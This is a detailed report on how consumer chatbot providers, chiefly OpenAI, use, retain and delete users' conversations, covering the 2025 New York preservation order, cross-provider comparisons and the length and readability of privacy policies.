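A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the predictions would have been better.

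If a batch includes the conversation about the numb hand, the adjustment might raise the probability the model gives to the word "diabetes" after "numbness in the hand can be a sign of" from 2.0% to 2.1% (invented figures). The program spreads that change over a huge number of weights and mixes it with the effects of everything else in the batch, and later batches move the same weights again. No record inside the model corresponds to her conversation. When OpenAI deletes the chat, it deletes the text the model learned from, but the weights stay as they are.

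The only sure way to remove a conversation's influence on a model would be to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do each time somebody deletes a chat. OpenAI does not offer to do this. Even when people ask it to correct false statements about them, it promises only to consider their requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

This matters less than it may sound for most conversations, because they leave only a faint statistical trace that nobody could connect to the user. Unusual details are more of a concern, since models sometimes memorise passages and can reproduce them. Removing names before training reduces that risk. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for private information about real people, which limits what they output but doesn't change what the weights contain.

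Deleting a chat can keep it out of a model only if the deletion happens before OpenAI copies the chat for training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes several stages, starting with preparing data. If a de-identified copy stays in a dataset that OpenAI uses again, later models could learn from it too, long after the original is deleted.

### When a court overrode the 30 days

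In 2025 a court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. The order came in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI by The New York Times and other news publishers, who wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. OpenAI was deleting some of those answers.

The judge handling the evidence, Ona Wang, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. At a hearing in January, she asked whether it could instead set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them. OpenAI objected that users had made their wishes clear and that privacy laws around the world provide for deletion. By May, OpenAI had still not clearly told her whether it would preserve the data voluntarily, and the publishers had told her that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI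 to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered deletions requested by users and those required by privacy laws, with no exception for Europe.

OpenAI lost two attempts to change this. Wang declined to reconsider on 16 May, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may well be true of a few people, but the order also covered everyone else's deleted chats.

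OpenAI told its users about the order in a post of 5 June, a little over three weeks after it was issued. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as most companies building on its models. It did not affect Enterprise and Edu accounts, or business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. OpenAI kept the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

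The post includes the question of whether the order violated the GDPR, but OpenAI does not answer it, replying that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, the legal basis of "legal obligation" covers duties under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an American court order does not qualify. OpenAI would probably have had to rely on its legitimate interest in obeying the court, and weigh that against the interests of people who had asked it to erase their conversations.

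The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached a deal that the court approved on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) treats Europeans differently from everyone else:

- OpenAI no longer has to preserve logs of requests that came from the EEA, Switzerland or the UK, including those it had already set aside.
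- It must keep the logs it had already set aside from the rest of the world. OpenAI describes these as data from April to September 2025.
- It must go on preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed websites, wherever the users are. The list includes sites whose names refer to Liverpool, Ireland and Andalusia.

The exemption depends on where the request came from, not where the person lives. As the deal is worded, it would not cover a Londoner who used ChatGPT on holiday in Florida that summer.

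OpenAI's privacy policy says that OpenAI may keep data longer when the law requires it, and gives a subpoena as an example. In this case, one order suspended deletion for most of ChatGPT's users for more than four months, in a dispute that had nothing to do with them. A reader of the policy would probably expect a legal demand to concern a particular person. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, expect other AI developers to face similar orders. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

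### One chat, deleted on day 10

For example, suppose the woman in Leeds asks about her hand in a regular chat on her own account on day 0, then deletes the chat on day 10.

| Day | Training off | Training on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | OpenAI stores the chat in her account | OpenAI stores the chat in her account |
| 0 to 10 | Staff or contractors may read it to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters | They may also read it to improve models, and OpenAI may put a de-identified copy into a training dataset |
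| 10 | The chat disappears from her account | The chat disappears from her account |
| By 40 | OpenAI removes the chat from its systems | OpenAI removes the chat, but not a de-identified copy |
| After 40 | Nothing remains unless a safety or legal exception applies | The copy remains with no stated end date, and any model trained on it keeps what it learned |

With training on, the outcome depends on whether OpenAI made the copy before day 10, which she cannot see. OpenAI may have even longer to make it, because it does not state in its policy whether it excludes a deleted chat from training while the chat awaits removal, between day 10 and day 40.

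Small differences in what she does can move her from one column to the other. If training is off but she clicks thumbs up on day 3, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. If she turns training off on day 5, OpenAI's promise not to train on new conversations does not clearly cover one from day 0. If she had used a Temporary Chat and never saved it, OpenAI would not have trained on it and could have kept it until about day 30.

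A court can change either column. If day 0 is 21 April 2025, she deletes the chat on 1 May and OpenAI should remove it by 31 May. Wang's order came on 13 May (day 22), when the chat had gone from the user's screen but could still have been on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI then had to keep it. The obligation ended on 26 September (day 158) at the earliest. In October, OpenAI announced that it no longer had to hold European conversations, but it did not say when it would erase them.

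## How do other chatbot providers' disclosures compare?

Like OpenAI, the other large providers of consumer chatbots train on people's conversations in both Europe and the United States unless users opt out. The providers differ in how users can opt out, what remains after a user deletes a chat, who may read chats, and how much data the chatbot takes from the company's other products. They also put this information in different kinds of documents, so what readers learn can depend on where they look.

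### Six American providers

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the policies behind Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT. By some estimates these companies have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The Stanford University researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to anything that covered the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each service and collected the documents they found at sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings, for 28 documents in total.

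The researchers coded the documents by hand, attaching labels from a common list to the relevant passages so they could compare the companies. Most of the labels came from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which all six companies have to follow, and some came from the GDPR. The labels covered the data a company collects and uses, how it stores and transfers the data, how long it keeps them, the legal basis it claims, whom it shares or sells data to, and what it excludes. The team added labels for AI training data because existing privacy laws have no category for them. A second researcher checked each person's coding.

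The CCPA calls for a privacy policy that describes a company's practices comprehensively, so King and colleagues looked for everything essential in the main policy. They found that nearly every company disclosed some of its uses of chat data only in a supplementary notice, a help page or an FAQ. For OpenAI, they needed six documents. They also note that companies usually email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the supplementary documents. Spreading disclosures across documents would count less heavily against the companies in Europe, because the GDPR allows layered notices.

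The study's main findings vary in how firm they are:

- **Training.** All six developers appear to train on chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is the thinnest. Its written privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in Nova's chat window, and in their summary table they marked Amazon's default as "Not Specified".
- **Retention.** Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. That label covers rather different practices. OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, whereas Meta says only that it keeps information for as long as it needs it.
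- **Children.** Four of the six appear to train on children's chats. Google does so for teenagers only if they opt in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred it, because these companies accept users from the age of 13 and don't say that they treat them differently. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic doesn't accept them at all.
- **Sensitive data.** Only Microsoft said that it removes names, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training. Others may do so without mentioning it in the documents the team read.

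These findings cover only what companies disclose. A company that doesn't mention teenagers may in practice exclude their chats, and nobody outside the company can check. The omission is still a finding, because a parent reading the same documents would learn no more than the researchers did.

### What changes when the documents are European

King and colleagues did not assess the policies under the GDPR. They noted only that every company that mentioned the GDPR claimed legitimate interests as a legal basis. Two later studies come closer to what a European user sees.

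*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the contract terms that six services offered an EU consumer on 6 November 2025: Claude, Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT, the French company Mistral's Le Chat, and the Chinese service DeepSeek. Christakis, who holds a chair on AI regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. He summarises this 2026 comparison for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*.

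Christakis found that all five train on consumer chats by default. Pandit and colleagues studied the contract terms and found that every provider except Google said it trains on what users type and on the chatbot's answers, and that users can only opt out. Free and paid users got the same terms. Google looks like an exception only because the researchers left out privacy policies that weren't part of the contract, and Google explains training in its Gemini privacy notice.

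Even specialists found it hard to determine what the terms said. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service, and their answers differed in 86 cases. Of these cases, 24 concerned Copilot and only two concerned Le Chat, whose terms fit into a single document. Microsoft's link to the Copilot terms led to a general marketing page on every device and browser the researchers tried.

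The default is the same in Europe, but the European documents contain information that the CCPA does not require. The most useful addition is the legal basis for each use of personal data. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026, Google relies on contract to answer a question and on legitimate interests to train models on it. It relies on consent for a few features, including the use of voice recordings to improve its services. Google therefore needs European users' consent to train on recordings of their voices, but not to train on the transcripts.

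European documents also name the data controller, which for UK users depends on the provider. Google Ireland is the controller for Gemini users in the EEA and Switzerland, while Google LLC in the United States is responsible for UK users. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Anthropic's Irish company also covers the UK, according to a policy clause reproduced in 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies.

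Whether Meta appears to offer a way to opt out of training depends on which documents are examined. King and colleagues could not find a clear one in its policies. In Europe, however, people can object because Meta relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (Meta, 2024) promised British adults a notification in the Facebook and Instagram apps explaining how to find an objection form. *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (Meta, 2025) announced notifications in the EU by app and email, and said Meta would train on adults' public posts and comments and on what people ask Meta AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the training was due to start on 27 May 2025.

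Meta described its approach as more transparent than that of many competitors. Its in-app notifications do reach people who would never open a privacy policy, but the objection it offers has gaps. According to a copy of the form, Meta applies an objection to future training on a person's public content and AI chats, but may still process information about them if someone else publicly posts a photo of them or mentions them in a public post.

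Private messages have a similar gap. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would not train on messages between friends and family. In March 2026, it amended the announcement to say that it may train on messages that someone in the chat chooses to share with its AI features. One member of a family group chat can therefore make the others' messages available for training.

### How Anthropic changed its default

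Until September 2025, Anthropic was the exception among the large American providers. In *Who can view my conversations?*, a help page from before then, the company said that by default it would not train on consumers' conversations unless users submitted them as feedback or its systems flagged them for a safety review.

In late August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would start training on consumer chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as giving users a choice to help improve Claude and strengthen its safeguards. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of Anthropic's coding tool with those accounts, but not to business, government or education customers. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would see a pop-up.

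The news report *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025) described Anthropic's pop-up. Large letters announced updates to the terms, and a big black "Accept" button sat at the bottom. Smaller print underneath mentioned training, next to a switch that Anthropic had already set to "On". Users who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch allowed the training.

Users could put off the decision at first. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) gave the deadline as 28 September. Anthropic then moved it to 8 October, as recorded in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, users had to make a choice to continue using Claude, although they could change the setting later.

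Under the GDPR, neither a pre-ticked box nor a switch preset to "On" counts as consent. But Anthropic's legal bases for training include legitimate interests, which doesn't require consent. Pandit and colleagues describe the change as a move from consent to legitimate interests. The pop-up's design is therefore more a question of fairness and transparency than of valid consent. The pop-up told every active user about the training before it began, which few privacy notices do. But it also combined the training choice with acceptance of new terms, against the Working Party's advice on announcing changes.

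Anthropic also describes the default differently in its help page and its privacy policy. *Is my data used for model training?*, the help page, says that the company uses chats if "you choose to allow us" to. The privacy policy says that it may use them "unless you opt out", according to ConductAtlas. Both statements are consistent with a setting that is on by default, but someone who reads only the help page would probably think she had to turn it on.

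The same choice determines how long Anthropic keeps the data. It keeps data for up to five years if users allow training and, as before, for 30 days if they refuse. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the five-year copies are stored in the company's training systems in a "de-identified" format. Christakis objects to this kind of bundling because a user who is happy to help improve the model may not want her conversations stored for five years. He recommends separate controls.

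The new rules applied only to new or resumed chats. Anthropic says it may train on the entire related conversation, so reopening a chat from 2024 to ask one more question could allow it to train on everything the user wrote there.

Anthropic has revised its policy several times since, including in September 2026. ConductAtlas's comparison shows that the July 2026 version added "Scientific Research" to the rows on training and research in the policy's table of legal bases. Scientific research is not one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, although the law relaxes some other rules for it. A reader without legal training is unlikely to work out what the new entry allows.

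### Where the providers differ

For Anthropic, Google and Meta, the table below relies mainly on their own documents. For Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, it relies on the three studies, and a dash marks any point that none of the studies reported on.

| Provider | How to stop training | After the user deletes a chat | Human review | Data from other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Switch in the privacy settings | Deletion within 30 days, with longer periods for flagged chats and feedback | For feedback and rule-breaking, and by a few staff if training is on | Connected apps, but no training on their raw content |
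| Google (Gemini) | Turn off "Keep activity" | Chats that reviewers have seen stay for up to three years | For quality and safety, with a prominent warning | Connected apps, Search and YouTube history, contacts |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Objection form | No fixed period (2025) | By contractors, according to press reports | Public posts, photos and comments by adults |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Opt-out | No indefinite retention (2025) | Mentioned in its terms | Bing, MSN and people's interactions with ads (2025) |
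| Mistral (Le Chat) | Opt-out | – | Not mentioned in its terms | – |
| DeepSeek | Opt-out | – | Possible, according to Christakis | – |

#### What opting out achieves

Anthropic's opt-out reaches further back than OpenAI's. Anthropic says that once a user turns the setting off, it will not use her previous chats for future training either. It can't remove them from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress.

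ChatGPT and Claude users can turn off training and keep their chat history, but Google controls both with one setting, Keep activity. If a user turns it off, Google doesn't train on her future chats, but they no longer appear in her history, and she loses the connection to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Christakis sees this as a trade-off that pushes people to leave the setting on, for example because they want to return to a draft or continue a long conversation about their health.

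None of these opt-outs is complete. Google's settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Anthropic still uses conversations that its safety systems flag, including to train its abuse-detection models. Feedback is the exception that users are most likely to trigger by accident. Christakis found at least two providers that let a single thumbs up or thumbs down override, without warning, an account-wide opt-out for the whole conversation, though he doesn't name them in his summary.

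Google's feedback collection covers more than one conversation. When a user who has turned off Keep activity sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Staff review this material, and Google can keep it for up to three years.

Pandit and colleagues' table lists only Anthropic as using data after an opt-out, but reading this as a ranking would be misleading. Anthropic looks worst on this point because it disclosed its feedback exception most formally, in the contract terms the researchers examined. OpenAI and Google explain theirs on help pages and in a privacy FAQ.

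#### What survives deletion

Suppose the woman in Leeds had asked Gemini about her numb hand and mentioned her diabetes, with Keep activity on. Google selects the chat for human review on day 5, and she deletes it on day 10. The chat disappears from her activity, but Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years. Google has disconnected that copy from her account, which it says is why deleting her activity does not delete it. She would not normally know that anyone had reviewed the chat. Christakis recommends that providers notify users when someone reviews their conversation, or let them see a log.

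Google removes a chat from a user's account after 18 months unless the user deletes it sooner or chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. OpenAI doesn't automatically remove chats by default.

With Claude, the chat would disappear from Anthropic's storage by day 40, and Anthropic promises not to use a deleted chat to train future models. OpenAI makes no such promise about copies it has already de-identified. But if Anthropic's automated systems had flagged her chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years and the score those systems gave it for up to seven. If she had clicked thumbs up, Anthropic would keep the conversation for five years.

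Google keeps temporary chats for the shortest time, 72 hours compared with up to 30 days at OpenAI. During that period, Google uses them to reply, to protect its users and the public, and to recover from system failures.

#### Who reads the conversations

Google gives the plainest warning about human review. Near the top of its Gemini notice, it says that reviewers look at some of the data and then asks users: "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, judge whether answers are poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Christakis found that Gemini was the only one of the five services to put a prominent warning of this kind in the chatbot itself, and he treats it as the benchmark for the others. OpenAI makes a similar request on a help page.

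The warning is honest, but it leaves users responsible for protecting their own privacy. Turning off Keep activity stops review for quality, but reviewers may still read chats to keep the service safe. Christakis argues that warnings can't be enough when a product encourages people to confide in it, and he proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. In that mode, the provider would not use conversations for training or ads, would delete them quickly, and would let staff see them only in defined exceptional cases.

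Anthropic describes more limited access, though not quite consistently. One help page says that by default its employees can't see conversations unless a user shares them as feedback or the company needs to enforce its rules. But another, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, says that when people allow training, a "small number of personnel" involved in it also have access, after Anthropic has separated the chats from the user's email address and other account identifiers. It advises people to be careful about sharing health records, passwords and financial details.

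Removing account details from chats doesn't necessarily hide who the user is. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

Pandit and colleagues found that only Mistral's terms listed in detail the outside companies involved and their roles. Since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has linked to details of the companies it sends data to, including their locations. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also warns people who sign up with a work email address that it may link their account to their employer's.

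#### What the chatbot gets from other services

Anthropic and Mistral mostly sell AI, while Google, Meta and Microsoft already have years of data about people from their other products. King and colleagues found it hard to tell from the documents whether using one product, such as Google Docs, produced training data for another.

Google's Gemini notice now lists many of the sources Gemini can draw on. Depending on a user's permissions and settings, these include her Search and YouTube history, contacts, call and message logs, emails, photos and the web page she has open. Google also uses information from connected apps to improve Gemini, whereas Anthropic says it doesn't train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the chat. A related risk is that data can leave the chat. Christakis found that what people tell Gemini or Grok can pass to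 the company's other services, often automatically.

The providers also differ on advertising. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will say so clearly if that changes, and Anthropic describes Claude as ad-free. According to Pandit and colleagues, in November 2025 Copilot was the only one of the six services whose terms allowed conversations to be used for advertising that could involve other companies, tracking and profiling. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT three months later.

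### One company, several sets of rules

Some providers give Europeans different disclosures because their data practices differ in Europe. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech* (Naidu, 2026) draws on 2025 records from Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in online services' policies and has followed these differences across countries. The table also includes OpenAI's ads, which Christakis describes for the United States.

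| Practice | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Meta uses AI chats to personalise ads and content | Since December 2025, with no opt-out | Left out of the update |
| LinkedIn trains AI on profiles and public posts | Already in place before 2025 | Introduced in 2025, with an opt-out |
| ChatGPT shows personalised ads | On by default for users who see ads | Only with consent |
| Gemini's Deep Research tool can search Gmail, Drive and Chat | Since November 2025 | Same, as part of a worldwide launch |

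Meta's policy update applies to users in the US but not to those in Ireland or South Korea. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that Facebook's revised policy covers people's prompts, the answers, the actions they request and their feedback. Meta can use these to personalise ads, and can share them with other Meta companies and with partners whose services connect to its products. Meta can also record what other people tell its AI about a user. Facebook removed a sentence that had limited the sharing of usernames and other identifying details with third parties.

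The two OpenAI policies differ in a similar way. In the United States, OpenAI turned on personalised ads by default, and these draw on past chats and stored memories if the user has memory switched on. Europeans have to agree to personalised ads first. The American policy is more informative, though, about OpenAI's own marketing partners.

Naidu attributes such differences to regulation and how strictly authorities enforce it. Meta's account supports this, because the company says it delayed training on Europeans' public content in 2024 while regulators clarified the rules. But Meta and LinkedIn both eventually began training AI on Europeans' data, with a way to opt out or object. European law seems to have delayed these uses and attached conditions to them more often than it has prevented them. If a European policy doesn't mention a practice, the company may therefore just not have introduced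 it there yet.

In the terms that Pandit and colleagues read, DeepSeek said that only Chinese law applied, wherever the consumer lived, while the other five providers acknowledged the consumer's local laws. Such a clause can't override the GDPR, but a European user who believed it would conclude that she had no rights against the company under European law.

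## How long and hard to read are the policies, and why?

OpenAI's European privacy policy takes about 20 minutes to read, not counting the help pages it links to. Other chatbot policies also run to thousands of words, and by the usual readability measure, readers need several years of university to follow them. The law explains some of the length, because the GDPR requires providers to disclose the items listed in Article 13. It does not explain the difficult or vague sentences, because Article 12 requires clear and plain language.

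### Chatbot policies next to other policies

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies, the oldest from 2021, and 115 supplementary documents such as addenda and help articles. They covered 11 providers in five countries. The 74 versions come from nine of these providers, because the researchers left out Google's and Meta's main policies, which apply to everything those companies do.

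The policy versions averaged 3,346 words. ByteDance's single policy was the shortest, at 2,113 words, and xAI's versions averaged 5,646. OpenAI's averaged only 2,797, partly because they include some from before ChatGPT existed.

Tao and colleagues estimate that chatbot providers' policies are on average about 53.6% longer than general software policies. Their baseline of 2,178 words, for March 2019, comes from *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021), which drew on archived copies of more than 100,000 websites. Tao and colleagues chose an old baseline because a website's policy from after 2022 may itself cover AI features.

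The choice of websites in the baseline matters more than its age. The collection includes many little-visited sites, which tend to have shorter policies. In *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) studied mostly popular sites and followed links from short summaries to the full text. Wagner's average was 3,599 words for the same month and 4,191 by March 2021. The chatbot policies are 7% shorter than the first average and 20% shorter than the second. Tao and colleagues do compare their policies with popular sites, but they use Wagner's average for 2018, 3,200 words.

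It is fairer to compare chatbots' policies with those of popular sites than with those of websites in general, since ChatGPT is among the five most visited websites, according to Pandit and colleagues. A chatbot's policy is probably about as long as those of other large online services and much longer than those of most websites.

In September 2024, the law firm Linklaters counted the words in the privacy notices of nearly 20 British public bodies and five large technology companies. Of the public bodies, the National Health Service had the longest notice, at 55,700 words. The Information Commissioner, who enforced the rules on privacy notices, had one of 22,000 words.

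| Policies | Year | Average words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine AI providers | 2021–2025 | 3,346 | Tao and colleagues |
| Websites of all sizes | 2019 | 2,178 | Amos and colleagues |
| Mostly popular websites | 2019 | 3,599 | Wagner |
| Mostly popular websites | 2021 | 4,191 | Wagner |
| UK public bodies | 2024 | 7,400 (3,700 without the two longest) | Linklaters |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 2024 | 27,000 | Linklaters |

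### Three versions of OpenAI's policy

Averages over several years don't show how fast a single policy can grow. OpenAI's European policy is now about two-thirds longer than it was in November 2024. The reading times below assume either 250 words a minute, as Wagner did, or 150, a guess at the pace of someone who slows down over legal terms.

| Version | Words | Minutes at 250 words | Minutes at 150 words | Rows in the table of legal bases |
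|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | about 3,020 | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| June 2026 | about 4,530 | 18 | 30 | 7 |
| August 2026 | about 5,100 | 20 | 34 | 10 |

Much of the growth up to June came from new features. OpenAI's 2024 version had nothing about uploading an address book, linking a teenager's account to a parent's, the Atlas browser or the Sora video app. In August the company removed Sora from the introduction and the list of content it collects, but added three table rows about ads, and the policy grew another 13% in under three months.

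OpenAI also added explanations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Europe privacy policy, adding new data categories* reported in February 2026 that a new version was longer and had a section on users' controls, so that people could understand their choices without moving between documents. The section on retention grew from about 145 words in 2024 to about 440. In 2024 it gave one concrete period, 30 days for temporary chats, and otherwise listed factors such as the sensitivity of the data. OpenAI has since sorted the data into three retention classes. The section takes longer to read, but readers can now work out what happens to an ordinary chat.

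Policies also change often. Tao and colleagues found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every two and a half months. Reading all of them in full at 250 words a minute would take about four hours.

### What the school grade measures

Researchers usually measure how hard a policy is to read with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level. It estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs, so that grade 12 is the last year of high school and grade 16 the last year of a bachelor's degree. Its inventors worked it out in 1975 for enlisted personnel in the US Navy. It uses only the length of sentences and the length of words:

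Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

OpenAI's policy contains the sentence "We may update this policy from time to time." It has 9 words and 12 syllables.

- Sentence length adds 0.39 × 9 = 3.51.
- Word length adds 11.8 × (12 ÷ 9) = 15.73.
- The grade is 3.51 + 15.73 − 15.59 = 3.65.

A nine-year-old should therefore be able to read the text, but it doesn't specify when OpenAI will change the policy, what might change or whether OpenAI will email users about it.

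Most adults could follow the first sentence of OpenAI's section on retention, which says that OpenAI keeps personal data while it needs them to provide its services, or for other purposes such as disputes, security and legal duties. But the sentence has 40 words and 70 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 15.6 + 20.65 − 15.59 = 20.66, which would put it beyond most people with a master's degree. Putting a full stop after the first 20 words, which cover providing the services, would lower the grade to 12.86 without changing any words.

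The formula also doesn't account for what words mean. "Legitimate interests" looks like ordinary English, and a reader who doesn't know that it carries a right to object will probably overlook it. The formula doesn't account for omissions either, so the grade of OpenAI's policy might well improve if the company deleted the section on retention. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, a 2023 systematic review, similarly criticizes readability research for concentrating on the text when the way people read matters just as much.

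Subject to those limits, the median reading grade of the chatbot policies was 14.77 in 2023, 15.66 in 2024 and 15.74 in 2025, up to August. Tao and colleagues compare this with a 2019 median of 13.2 from Amos and colleagues. The difference between the 2019 and 2025 medians is nominally two and a half years of university.

The gap between chatbot and website policies may be narrower than it appears. *LADFA* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 50,000 policies from popular English-language websites, which found a mean grade of 14.87, much closer to the chatbot figures. Wagner also applied two other formulas to the same set of 2021 policies, and estimated that the median policy needed 16.7 years of education by one and 13.4 by the other. The choice of formula alone can therefore make a larger difference than the gap between chatbots and websites.

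The software used to calculate these grades adds to the uncertainty. Wagner tested five free programs and found that they count sentences and syllables differently, and that most disagree about which of two policies is harder to read. Lists and tables are a particular problem because their entries often have no full stops, so a program may count a whole list as one sentence. Amos and colleagues removed them before measuring. Tao and colleagues describe removing page footers and similar clutter, but not lists or tables. If they left these in, chatbot policies could score as harder to read simply because they contain so many lists.

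It seems safe to say that chatbot policies are hard to read and were not getting easier up to 2025. It is much less certain that they are harder to read than the policies of comparable companies. Linklaters gave the five technology companies' notices a grade of 12, although those notices are several times as long as the average chatbot policy.

### Counting vague words

Tao and colleagues measured vagueness by counting the sentences that contain at least one "obfuscating" word, such as "might" or "sometimes". The word list comes from a study of period-tracking apps. By this measure, 81% of sentences in chatbot policies were vague in 2023, 76% in 2024 and 75% in 2025.

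They compare this with Wagner's figure of 72% for websites in 2021. A gap of three percentage points between texts from different years is weak support for their conclusion that chatbot policies are vaguer than others. Long sentences are also more likely to contain a listed word, so the measure partly reflects sentence length, which the school grade already counts.

Counting hedging words doesn't separate harmless vagueness from the kind that matters. The count includes the "may" in "We may update this policy", which does readers almost no harm, but misses "vendors and service providers", the category that has to cover Project Lily's contractors.

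In November 2024, OpenAI wrote in its privacy policy that it "may use" personal data for a list of purposes, "may disclose" them to vendors and affiliates, and "may determine" a user's general location. By June 2026 it had removed "may" from all three statements, which is an improvement by the Working Party's standards. OpenAI has changed its statement that it de-identifies personal data more than once. Tao and colleagues report that it removed "may" from this sentence in its European policy and later put it back. By June 2026 it had removed the word again.

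One "may" appears in all three versions, in the sentence about training on users' content. It is defensible, because OpenAI doesn't train on the chats of people who have opted out, and it may not use every chat of those who haven't. But the company could instead write that it uses people's chats for training unless they opt out. It comes close to this in the table further down, where it says it uses content "if training is enabled".

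### New products and new data

Tao and colleagues tried to find out why the policies change by comparing each version with the one before it. A program split both versions into sentences, ignored those that appeared in both, and paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. It recorded a modification if the two were similar enough and a deletion if not. Unpaired new sentences counted as additions. This produced 3,463 edits, about 53 per revision. Two of the researchers sorted the edits by subject and agreed on 92.8% of them before discussing the rest.

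Most of the edits were additions, often made several at a time. The largest group of edits concerned the data that the provider itself collects and how it uses them. Passages for particular countries and groups, such as Californians or children, also changed often, and OpenAI edited these more than any other provider.

The policies may have grown because companies add text when they add features. OpenAI's first update after the release of ChatGPT, in early 2023, introduced "User Content" as a category of data. Mistral stated that it "does not collect private or customer data" until it launched its products in December 2023, when it began describing what it collects. Each new feature can bring a new type of data, a new recipient and a new purpose with its own legal basis, as OpenAI's ads did.

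Covering many products and features in one policy makes it longer. Someone who pays for ChatGPT Plus never sees an ad but still has to get past three rows about ads. The policy also covers connecting an address book, which most users will never do. Companies with more products have even longer policies. The longest in Wagner's sample in 2021 was Microsoft's, which took 152 minutes to read. Google has a separate notice for Gemini, so Gemini users can skip the text about maps and video, but they may need the main policy as well.

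### Evidence on the effect of law

To see what prompted the revisions, Tao and colleagues drew up a timeline of 18 product launches and actions by regulators or governments. Companies often changed their policies when they launched a product, but responded more slowly to regulators. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train xAI's chatbot Grok, and xAI added a section for Europeans to its policy nearly three months later. Some events, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, had no visible effect.

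Tao and colleagues treat these matches as correlations, not proof of cause. Some matches would be expected by chance. OpenAI made 21 revisions in 52 months, and if these had been evenly spaced, a new version would have appeared within a month after a randomly chosen day about 40% of the time. The dates are also approximate, because they are the days on which an internet archive saved copies.

A policy change soon after a regulator's action is more likely to be a response to it if the new text addresses a specific complaint. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because it considered that OpenAI wasn't telling people enough about how it used their data. A month later, OpenAI added explanations of its legal bases and of model training to its policy. Because these additions addressed the authority's complaint, they are unlikely to be a coincidence, though the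 timing alone could be.

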